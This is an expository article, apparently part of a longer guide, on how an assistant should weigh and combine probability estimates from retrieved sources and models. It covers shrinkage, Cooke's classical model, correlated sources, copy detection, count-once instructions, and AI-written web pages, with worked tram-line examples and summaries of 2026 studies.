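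Short records exaggerate differences between sources. Suppose a new site announced all three of the lines that opened on time and neither of the two that opened late. Its observed rates are 100% and 0%, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the assistant should believe whatever the site says next. The remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves the observed rate toward a typical one:

estimated rate = (observed count + m × typical rate) ÷ (number of cases + m)

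The number m says how many cases the typical rate is worth. It should be large if sources of this kind are much alike and small if they vary a lot. The typical rates could come from other local news sites, or from how often retrieved pages prove right in the assistant's ordinary use. With typical rates of 80% and 20% and an m of 10:

| Site's record | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Tram line, from 0.30 |
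|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.63 |
| 3 of 3 on-time lines, 0 of 2 late lines | 85% | 17% | 5.1 | 0.69 |
| 60 of 60 on-time lines, 0 of 40 late lines | 97% | 4% | 24 | 0.91 |

The record also has to come from questions similar to the one at hand. This matters most for the assistant's own reliability, because training data may contain the answers to old questions. In Douven's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions resolved before its training ended and 44% of those resolved later. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second among the 15 models on the full set but ninth on a set of 94 questions resolved after all the models' training ended. An assistant that judged itself by the older questions would give its own estimates too much weight on recent events. For established facts, such as boiling points, the older questions are the better guide to its reliability.

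#### Cooke's classical model

Accuracy on past questions can also set the weights in a linear pool. In the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts first answer test questions about quantities whose true values the analyst knows. For each quantity, the expert gives three figures that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the scale into four ranges. If an expert is calibrated, the true values for 20 test questions should split about 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the ranges, from lowest to highest.

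The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that a calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this one did:

| True values in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The last expert is badly overconfident. Half of the true values fell in the two outer ranges, which should contain only a tenth of them.

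An expert can be calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures *informativeness*, which is how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a spread-out background distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times informativeness, and is zero if the accuracy falls below a cutoff.

Accuracy affects this product much more than informativeness does. Even if the overconfident expert in the last row were three times as informative as the expert in the middle row, the overconfident expert would get about 1/2,000 of the weight. This protects the pool from precise but wrong answers, but it also discards experts whose errors the analyst could have corrected. An assistant could find its own weight by answering test questions, but it can't test most web pages this way because they cover only the questions their authors chose.

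### Fitted weights for pairs of models

With a long enough record, a computer can find the weights that would have worked best. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of language models in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, using forecasts from ForecastBench. They formed 16 overlapping groups of models that had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes/no questions. In each group, they tested whether any two weaker models, combined, could match the model with the best Brier score.

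The researchers used about half of the questions to fit a weight for each model in a pair and the other half to test the result. The linear rule adds the weighted probabilities and caps the sum at one, while the log-odds rule adds the weighted log-odds. The weights can't be negative but don't have to add up to one. Across 1,121 pairs, the fitted linear rule matched or beat the group's best model 28% of the time, compared with 7% for the fitted log-odds rule. Without fitting, the figures were 6% for a simple average and 5% for averaged log-odds.

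Peng and colleagues also made groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, which allow more precise comparisons. These are the Brier scores for the six largest, with 95% intervals:

| Models in group | Best single model | Best log-odds pair | Best linear pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.153 ± 0.006 | 0.143 ± 0.007 | 0.137 ± 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.154 ± 0.006 | 0.167 ± 0.007 | 0.147 ± 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.177 ± 0.006 | 0.170 ± 0.005 | 0.148 ± 0.005 |
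| 6 | 0.168 ± 0.007 | 0.164 ± 0.006 | 0.141 ± 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.159 ± 0.007 | 0.153 ± 0.007 | 0.138 ± 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.144 ± 0.007 | 0.167 ± 0.006 | 0.146 ± 0.006 |

The linear pair is better than the log-odds pair in every group, and in five of the six their intervals don't overlap. The linear pair is also clearly better than the best single model in four groups, while the log-odds pair isn't clearly better in any. However, Peng and colleagues chose each pair by its score on the test questions, and the intervals don't account for that choice, so the pairs probably look better than they are. Comparing the two rules on the same pairs avoids much of this problem. In one of the original 16 groups, made up mostly of older models, the linear rule was better for all 28 pairs, by 0.018 to 0.038.

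#### What the linear weights correct

The weights may explain why the linear rule did so well. In the seven-model group, it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.52 and Mistral Large a weight of 0.14, which add up to only 0.66. Two forecasts of 0.50 therefore combine to 0.33, as they would in an ordinary linear pool with a third forecast that is always zero and has a weight of 0.34. This helps if models tend to overestimate the chance of an event. The log-odds rule can't make this correction, because it combines two forecasts of 0.50 into 0.50 whatever the weights.

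The results for the 16 original groups fit this explanation. In the five where Peng and colleagues found the largest gains from pairing, the best linear pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In seven groups made up mainly of newer models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weights add up to between 0.99 and 1.06, which is almost an ordinary average. The linear rule's advantage may therefore come largely from correcting a bias in older models. The study doesn't test a log-odds rule with an added constant, like b in Platt scaling, which would be a fairer comparison.

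Pairing models has a benefit beyond recalibration. When Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to each weaker model on its own, the best result matched the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups.

### Why the theoretically favored rule can lose

Multiplying odds is right when the sources are calibrated, their evidence is separate, and the starting point is known, but real sources rarely meet all three conditions. In the groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, the weights in the best log-odds pairs add up to between 0.65 and 0.85. The multiplicative pool would give each model a weight of 1, for a total of 2. Overconfidence and evidence shared between the models both lower the right weights.

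An overconfident estimate also distorts the result more when log-odds are averaged instead of probabilities. Suppose three models give a claim probabilities of 0.99, 0.40 and 0.40. Their average is 0.60, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.78, because the log-odds scale stretches probabilities near 0 and 1 and so gives the 0.99 more influence. The higher figure makes better use of the first model's information if its near-certainty is justified, but the plain average limits the harm if that model is overconfident.

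This may explain why averaging log-odds did badly in Douven's study. On the 94 questions resolved after training, the ten larger models scored 0.360 when Douven averaged their log-odds and 0.312 when he averaged their probabilities (lower is better). A logistic regression that learned weights for all 15 models from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so the improvement came from large gains on a minority of them. Its score was also barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50.

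Fitted weights have their own errors, which are larger when the record is shorter. Peng and colleagues fitted each pair on at least about 500 questions, and the fitted linear rule still did worse than a simple average for 15% of pairs. An assistant will seldom have that many resolved forecasts from one website. With 20, it would do better to start from weights that suit forecasting sites in general and move toward weights fitted to the site's own record as that record grows.

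## Correlation among retrieved sources

Suppose the assistant retrieves three pages that each give the tram line an 80% chance of opening this year. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies its odds by 4 for each page, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.96. But if all three pages copied the same forecast, they provide only as much evidence as one page, and the probability should rise only to 0.63. Each additional copy increases the error, and two more would raise the assistant's estimate to 0.998.

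Most real cases lie between copying and independence. Three reporters at a press conference about an unfinished track hear the same announcement, but one of them might also have walked along the track. An assistant therefore needs a way to count a partly dependent source as a fraction of an independent one.

### The effective number of sources

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published the standard answer in 1985. Suppose k sources estimate the same quantity, such as the length of a tram trip. Their errors are normal and have the same variance, v, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. Since nothing distinguishes the sources, the best way to combine them is a plain average. The variance of that average comes from k individual variances and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv each:

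variance of the average = [kv + k(k − 1)ρv] ÷ k² = v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

The average of n independent sources would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of sources*:

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0, n equals k. When ρ is 1, n is 1 however many sources there are. In between, n rises with k but never passes 1/ρ:

| Correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
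|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the earlier trip-time example, ten pages would reduce the assistant's standard deviation from 6 minutes to 0.9 if their errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the ten pages would provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the standard deviation would be 1.7 minutes. With the same correlation, a million pages would reduce it only to 1.6 minutes.

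Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows where the ceiling comes from. When several reports describe one document, each report's error combines the document's own error, which all the reports share, with mistakes made in reading it. If the reading mistakes are independent, ρ is the share of the total error variance that comes from the document. More readings average out the reading mistakes, but they can't add information that the document doesn't contain.

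Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and worked out their revenue. The memo's error accounted for 33% of the variance, so unlimited readings of one memo should have been about as informative as three independent reports. Treating 32 readings as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true revenue only 26% of the time.

Correcting for the shared memo helped a great deal, but coverage still fell as low as 85%. The model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading mistakes. Including this raises ρ to 0.81, so unlimited readings are worth only 1.2 reports. With that correction, coverage was between 94% and 95%. An assistant that sends one page to several copies of itself therefore gains very little from their agreement. (A model can also share errors with the pages themselves.)

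When there were 16 reports from 16 different memos, assuming independence did no harm. Both methods had a coverage of 93%.

### Yes/no claims

The formula is exact for normal errors but only approximate for yes/no claims. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses a model of a source that gives exact results. In this model, the source has its own reading of the facts, which may be wrong, and issues several reports that each state that reading, apart from occasional random slips.

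Suppose a newsroom is behind three pages about the tram line, and each page is right 80% of the time. If the correlation between two pages' being right is 0.3, the newsroom's reading is right 90% of the time and each page misstates it 13% of the time. All three pages say the line will open this year:

| Correlation | Probability from the formula | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
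| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The exact values are lower because a few agreeing pages are enough to establish what the newsroom thinks. After that, the only doubt left is whether the newsroom is right, and more pages don't reduce it. With a correlation of 0.3, no number of agreeing pages from this newsroom can raise the assistant's estimate much past 0.80.

The effective number can also serve as the extremizing multiplier, but for yes/no claims from one source the multiplier should be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

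### When the correlation is unknown

An assistant can rarely tell from two pages how they are related. When two pages both say the line will open, the assistant should give that a probability of 0.63 if one page copied the other and 0.87 if they are independent, but the wording of the pages could be the same in either case. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports and their reliability can be right in both cases. In this example, any single answer is wrong by at least 0.12 in one of them.

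The assistant can still apply Bayes' rule if it can estimate the probability that one page copied the other. If it puts that probability at 0.5, the likelihood ratio of two matching announcements is 6, and the assistant's estimate rises to 0.72. This is below 0.75, the midpoint of 0.63 (if one page copied the other) and 0.87 (if the pages are independent), because the match makes copying more likely.

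#### Covariance intersection

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often have no such probability. In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed *covariance intersection*, which is safe whatever the correlation. Instead of adding two estimates' precisions, it averages them:

new precision = w × first precision + (1 − w) × second precision

The new estimate is the average of the two estimates, weighted by their shares of this total. For normal distributions the result is the same as a logarithmic pool with weights w and 1 − w. If an estimate arrives twice, the rule returns it unchanged, a property called *idempotence*. The stated precision of the result never exceeds what the evidence supports, provided that the same is true of both inputs.

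Covariance intersection is safe, but it loses precision when the sources are independent. Combining ten independent pages, each with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, should reduce the standard deviation to 0.95 minutes, but covariance intersection leaves it at 3. For a single quantity, the value of w that gives the highest precision puts all the weight on the more precise estimate.

Covariance intersection is more useful when sources are precise about different quantities. Suppose one page gives the trip time to within 1 minute and the waiting time to within 10, and another page does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives both times to within 1.4 minutes. If the pages' errors were independent, combining them would give both to within 1.0 minute. Relying on either page alone would leave one of the two times uncertain by 10 minutes.

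Thierry Denœux introduced the cautious rule in 2008 as an idempotent method for belief functions, a different way of representing uncertainty. Later methods recover some of the lost information by using what is known about the overlap. *Split covariance intersection*, for example, separates the part of each error known to be independent from the part whose correlation is unknown. Bara advises adding up evidence known to be independent, modeling known dependence, and using the cautious rules only when dependence is unknown.

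### Inferring copying from shared errors

Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because sources that are right would agree even without copying, since they describe the same world.

Suppose two sites answer questions about which of the city's eleven tram lines serves a given stop. Each is right 80% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong lines. Independent sites would name the same wrong line on 0.4% of questions. If one site copied the other, that would happen on 20%, so one shared mistake has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of copying. A shared correct answer has a ratio of 0.80/0.64 = 1.25, so about 18 of them are as strong evidence of copying as one shared mistake. If the assistant starts with odds of 1 to 100 that one site copies the other, two shared mistakes raise them to 25 to 1.

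A shared mistake is strong evidence of copying only if two sites would be unlikely to make it separately. If a single misconception is popular, independent sites will both repeat it on 4% of questions, and the likelihood ratio for copying falls from 50 to 5.

Scholars who reconstruct the family tree, or *stemma*, of a text's manuscripts face the same difficulty. *Testing stemmata against the evidence* (2026) examines a Latin text with 54 surviving manuscripts. For each proposed family, it counts the places where the members share a wording found in no other manuscript. An editor must still judge whether the shared wording is a change inherited from a common ancestor, part of the text from which all the manuscripts descend, or a change that two scribes could easily have made independently.

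The same reasoning applies to a group of sources. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests panels of language models that judge whether claims are true. It gives them false claims and compares how often all the judges wrongly accept the same claim with the rate expected if their errors were independent, which is the product of their individual error rates. If three judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, all three would accept the same false claim 0.1% of the time. If the real figure is 4%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. When joint errors exceed the expected rate, *JuryProbe* stops treating agreement as sufficient and checks claims against outside evidence.

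These methods need questions with known answers. With a single new claim, an assistant has to look for signs of copying in the text.

### Finding copies in the text

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 by the five-word sequences they contained, and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and missed many matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs checked, 52 were stories from a news agency, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

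This method found 92% of reprints with light edits but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. Metales and colleagues therefore tried measuring how many of the names, dates and figures in the later article are missing from the earlier one. A rewrite usually repeats the earlier article's details, while independent reporting adds new ones. This test caught 81% to 91% of the models' rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports.

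However, it caught only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with an earlier article. Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add details of their own, so their articles look independent even when the central claim comes from the press release.

Similarity of wording can also make sources look more or less independent than they are. Bara grouped reports by how similar their accompanying explanations were. Changing only the wording of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while replacing one underlying document with four changed it by 0.04. An identifier for the evidence itself is a better signal. In medicine, for example, two papers with the same trial registration number describe the same patients, even if their text is very different.

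### The count-once instruction

A simple remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested whether this helps, using puzzles in which the right probability is known exactly. Each puzzle has a hidden yes/no fact with a prior probability of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Two independent sources each issue three reports. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between reports from the same source takes one of four values:

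| Correlation | Source's reading is right | Second agreeing report adds | Third agreeing report adds | Three agreeing reports are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last three columns use one independent report as the unit. In the top row, the source is always right and all errors are random slips, so its three reports are independent even though they share a source label. In the bottom row, the second and third reports only repeat the first.

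#### What the rule costs

The instruction for each source was to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". Suppose the prior is 0.50 and the answer in all six reports is yes. Counting one report per source gives a probability of 0.78, which is correct if each source's reports are copies. If all six reports are independent, 0.78 is too low and the correct probability is 0.98.

Because the puzzles have exact answers, Shao and colleagues could calculate the cost of a rule before testing any model. These are the average squared differences between each rule's probability and the right one:

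| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority answer | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Discount reports for overlap | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

A source's reports may disagree, so taking the majority answer is better than taking the earliest report. If two reports are "yes" and one is "no", the earliest-report rule has a one-in-three chance of wrongly counting the source as a "no". When the correlation is below 1, a source with this split counts as exactly one report for its majority answer.

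The overlap discount comes from *Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents whose retrieved documents partly overlap and applies the discount outside the model. In Shao and colleagues' adaptation, each report counts as one-fifth of a report. Three exact copies together therefore count as only 0.6 of a report, which is too little because they should still count as one.

Removing reports with identical wording can be even worse. When all the reports used the same sentence, this left at most one "yes" and one "no", discarding independent reports along with copies. The loss at a correlation of zero was 0.0685.

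#### What happened to the models

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 puzzles, 744 at each level of correlation, to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt stated the prior, reliability and correlation, and showed which source each report came from. Each model answered every puzzle with and without the count-once instruction. A model's *paired gain* is how much its average squared error falls when it receives the instruction.

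Without it, Opus was already within 0.001 of the right probability on all but two of the puzzles, and Sol on all but one. Haiku gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level. When the three reports were complete copies, it counted them as 2.9 reports instead of one. Luna gave agreeing sources too little weight and often just repeated the prior.

These are the results for the puzzles with independent reports:

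| Model | Answers that match the rule, out of 744 | Squared error without the instruction | Squared error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 744 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| Sol | 744 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 |
| Haiku | 727 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| Luna | 165 | 0.0789 | 0.0648 |

Opus and Sol did worse because they followed the instruction perfectly. They had been using all six reports correctly, but the instruction made them discard four, which accounted for their entire loss.

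Luna improved even though it mostly failed to follow the rule. It matched the rule's answer on 165 puzzles, but on 164 of those the answer was the prior, because the two earliest reports disagreed and canceled out. On the 415 puzzles where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna matched it once. The instruction seems to have helped by moving some of Luna's answers away from the prior, and its departures from the rule tended to be toward the right answer.

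Haiku matched the rule on 727 puzzles when the reports were independent and on 729 when they were copies, but following the rule had opposite effects in the two cases. Its paired gain rose from −0.0295 to +0.0302, becoming positive somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. As the correlation rose, Haiku's own overcounting did more harm and the rule became more accurate.

Checking that a model follows an instruction to count correlated sources only once doesn't show that the instruction is useful. A developer can measure the gain by comparing Brier scores with and without the instruction on the same set of questions with known answers. The developer doesn't need to know the true probabilities, because the part of the Brier score that comes from unavoidable uncertainty is the same in both cases and cancels.

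A gentler note was safer for the four models. It stated that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source add whatever the generating process implies, and that the model should avoid counting either too much or too little. The largest average loss for any model at any correlation was 0.0002, but the note helped Haiku less than the count-once instruction did when the reports were copies. Listing the reports under their sources had little effect on the four-model average.

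Real pages don't come with a stated correlation. In a follow-up on 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues replaced the correlation with a verbal description and withheld the figures behind it. Opus then gave the exact probability on only 319 puzzles and Sol on 435, though both had done so on all 998 when the correlation was stated. Some of this drop was inevitable, since the models no longer had enough information to calculate the answer. The near-perfect results therefore show how well these models use a known correlation, but not whether they can estimate one.

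### How models respond to repeated evidence

Other studies from 2026 give models less information about their sources, or present it less directly. In one experiment, Metales and colleagues showed four older models false claims about invented people, so that the reports were the only evidence. Each claim came with either one report or three identical copies from different outlets:

| Model | Accepted after one report | Accepted after three copies | Accepted after three copies and a note that they share one source |
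|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it and rejected every claim, including true ones. Three reprints of one story provide no more evidence than one report, so the note should have returned the model's acceptance rate to about 64%, its rate after a single report.

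Telling a model about sources can also weaken the effect of evidence that isn't repeated. In *Copies or Sources?* (2026), Gao, Li and colleagues compare models' answers with exact probabilities for independent sensors. Shao and colleagues cite its finding that statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This loss is small, multiplying the odds by 0.89 to 0.96, but in the same direction as the loss from the count-once instruction.

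Some newer models distinguish a new observation from a new speaker repeating an old one. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) built 500 scenarios with conflicting reports that state who observed what. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed them by 6. Giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by 59 points, compared with 75 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. But in another set of scenarios from the same benchmark, whether the reports shared an observation changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point, so results from one arrangement of the evidence may not apply to another.

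A model can recognize that two reports share their evidence and still fail to discount them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds this in medical fact-checking, where models give too much weight to a second report of the same clinical trial. One of its test cases, on treatment for septic shock, pairs a trial's main paper with either a later report on the same trial or the main paper of an independent trial.

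#### The effect of how a system divides the text

The way a retrieval system divides text into records can change how much weight a language model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words supporting an answer, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

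Part of the effect came from the extra headers and labels. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of slots and the same total length, the effect still went in the same direction in all 16 comparisons, but ranged from 1 to 13 points. A system that cuts a long page into chunks may therefore give that page more influence than a short page with the same evidence.

The effect varies by model. In a further test, the four records were different kinds of text, all based on one marketing brief for a fictional product. Presenting them separately raised the product's chances by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered them by 4 points in Mistral-7B. These figures are averages, and the results also varied widely with the order of the records.

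Grouping pages from the same source is better than keeping one and deleting the rest, because the pages can contain different facts. When Liu and colleagues added three more passages from the same source to a single record, the probability of the supported answer rose by 3 to 30 points. A system can remove repeated sentences from a group and keep what each page adds.

#### Removing copies before the model reads them

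Metales and colleagues tested the simpler approach of showing a model only the earliest report from each group of copies. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used their two copy detectors together. Phi-4's acceptance of copied false claims fell from about 60% to 9%, and Llama 3.2's fell from about 60% to 7%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2 percentage points for Phi-4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. When the copies were rewrites with invented details, Phi-4 still accepted 34% of the false claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 25%.

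Replacing the model's judgment with a rule that accepts any claim from two separate sources worked badly. In a simulation with a detector that finds 92% of copies, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 57%, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. Someone spreading a false claim can therefore defeat the rule by publishing more copies. Two outlets that agree to publish the same false story in their own words defeat it every time, because the detector has no copy to find.

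## Overlap between what the model knows and what it retrieves

A model's internal estimate comes from its training text, which may have included the retrieved page, the press release behind it, or other articles that copied either one. The estimate and the page may therefore not be independent. If an assistant adds its own log-odds to the page's, it may count some evidence twice, and it could not detect this from the two numbers alone.

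### Subtracting the shared part

Suppose 20% of similar tram lines open on schedule, and the operator has announced that work on this one is on time. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 2. The model read it in training, and the forecaster read it before writing the page. Each also has evidence that the other lacks:

| Log-odds from | Model | Forecaster | Both, counting shared parts once |
|---|---|---|---|
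| Base rate | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Announcement | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Other evidence | −0.15 | 2.08 | 1.93 |
| Total | −0.85 | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Dividing out only the shared prior gives 0.87, because the announcement still counts twice. Subtracting the announcement once as well gives 0.77. In general,

pooled log-odds = internal log-odds + reported log-odds − log-odds justified by what both sides share

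Here the base rate and the announcement together justify log-odds of −0.69, a probability of 0.33.

The correction matters most when the two sides agree for the same reason. If the model and the forecaster both give 0.80, the result depends on how much of their confidence comes from the announcement:

| Likelihood ratio of the announcement | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (no shared evidence) | 0.98 |
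| 2 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the announcement accounts for both estimates completely. The page confirms only that the model remembered it correctly.

Disagreement can be more informative than agreement when the model and a page draw on the same sources, because they should normally give the same answer. A mismatch may mean that the facts have changed since training, that the model reproduced them incorrectly, or that the page contains a mistake.

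Suppose that 100 of 1,000 facts about a city's trams have changed since the model's training, and that the retrieved pages have the current version of all 100. Of the other 900 facts, the model gets 90 wrong and the pages get a different 45 wrong. The model and the pages then disagree about 235 facts, and the pages are right about 190 of them, or 81%. If none of the facts had changed and the error rates were the same, the pages would be right in only 67% of disagreements. An error in a shared source wouldn't cause a disagreement, because the model and the page would both repeat it.

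### What a model keeps from its training text

Models remember only part of their training data, so retrieving text they have already seen can still help. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, trained models of several sizes and then let them search the same datasets. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, searching raised the smallest model's score from 49% to 61% and the largest model's from 76% to 82%. Gains on MMLU were similar when the researchers limited the search to about as much text as the model had seen in training. Some of the improvement may come from the extra processing that a longer prompt allows.

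An assistant should therefore subtract only the part of the shared evidence that the model retained. Suppose the forecaster's 0.80 rests entirely on the announcement, which has a likelihood ratio of 16, and the model retained only enough of it for a ratio of 4. The model's estimate is then 0.50. Since the forecaster has all of the model's evidence, the right answer is 0.80. Subtracting the announcement's full weight would leave the estimate at 0.50 and lose what the page added. Shao and colleagues found the same kind of loss when their count-once instruction made accurate models discard independent reports.

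### Pages written by language models

Web pages can also contain answers that came from a model. If someone asks a chatbot about the tram line and publishes the answer, an assistant built on the same model may later retrieve that answer and treat it as outside confirmation. This is a particular risk because models tend to adopt errors they already favor.

AI-written text is now common on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for detection errors. They estimate that 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected.

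Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, give a lower figure of 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. They counted the pages that one detector flagged and did not correct for its errors, which may explain part of the difference. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

Search engines return many pages written mostly by AI. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) found that sites with mostly AI-written text made up at least 13.6% of the sites Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025. About two-thirds of the searches had at least one such site in the top 20 results. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) found no significant sign that Bing ranked these sites lower.

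AI assistants also cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could check 19,154 of the cited sources, and a detector classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

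These figures describe who wrote the text, not where its claims came from. A reporter who visits the track and has AI polish the article still adds new evidence, while a page that a model wrote from memory adds almost none. The method in *DeGenTWeb* usually distinguishes polished text from generated text, since it flagged at most 3 of 328 sites that a model had only polished. But it doesn't show whether a model wrote a page from an expert's notes or from memory.

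### Errors that different models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, which makes a page written by another model less useful as confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions on each of two leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on the other, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

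Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would be expected to share more errors than if they chose at random. But shared errors make agreement weaker confirmation, whatever their cause.

Newer models also tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mix of benchmarks. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 when both models came from the same company and 0.46 when they came from different companies.

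Together, these two tendencies greatly reduce the value of agreement. Take a question with four options and a model that is right 80% of the time. A second model, equally accurate, wrote a page that gives the same answer:

| How the second model errs | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 12 | 0.98 |
| On independent questions, but with the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 6.7 | 0.96 |
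| The same, but with a correlation of 0.5 in which questions they get wrong | 2.5 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong and on 10% of the others.

Consulting more models doesn't remove the errors they all share. Chen found that all 67 models in a pool failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), compared with the roughly 2% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provides about as much information as two independent judges.

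### Repeated answers and the shared-bias theorem

Asking the same model again adds even less information. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) states a theorem about multiplying estimates that share an error. If each estimate equals the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error, multiplying the distributions and rescaling gives exactly the right combined distribution for someone with no prior opinion.

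If the estimates also share a fixed bias, the pooled estimate approaches the truth plus the bias, while its stated variance keeps shrinking as the number of estimates grows. The chance that its interval contains the truth therefore falls toward zero. For example, suppose a model's estimates of a tram trip are 5 minutes too long on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 6 minutes:

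| Number of estimates | Stated standard deviation | 95% intervals that contain the true time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 87% |
| 4 | 3 minutes | 62% |
| 9 | 2 minutes | 29% |
| 25 | 1.2 minutes | 1% |

Zou and Liu also measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as the price of a house, and compared the answers with real or simulated data. Errors in a model's repeated answers had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99, and rewording the question hardly changed this. Correlations between the two models were 0.89 to 0.99. An average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer. By the effective-number formula, 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent ones.

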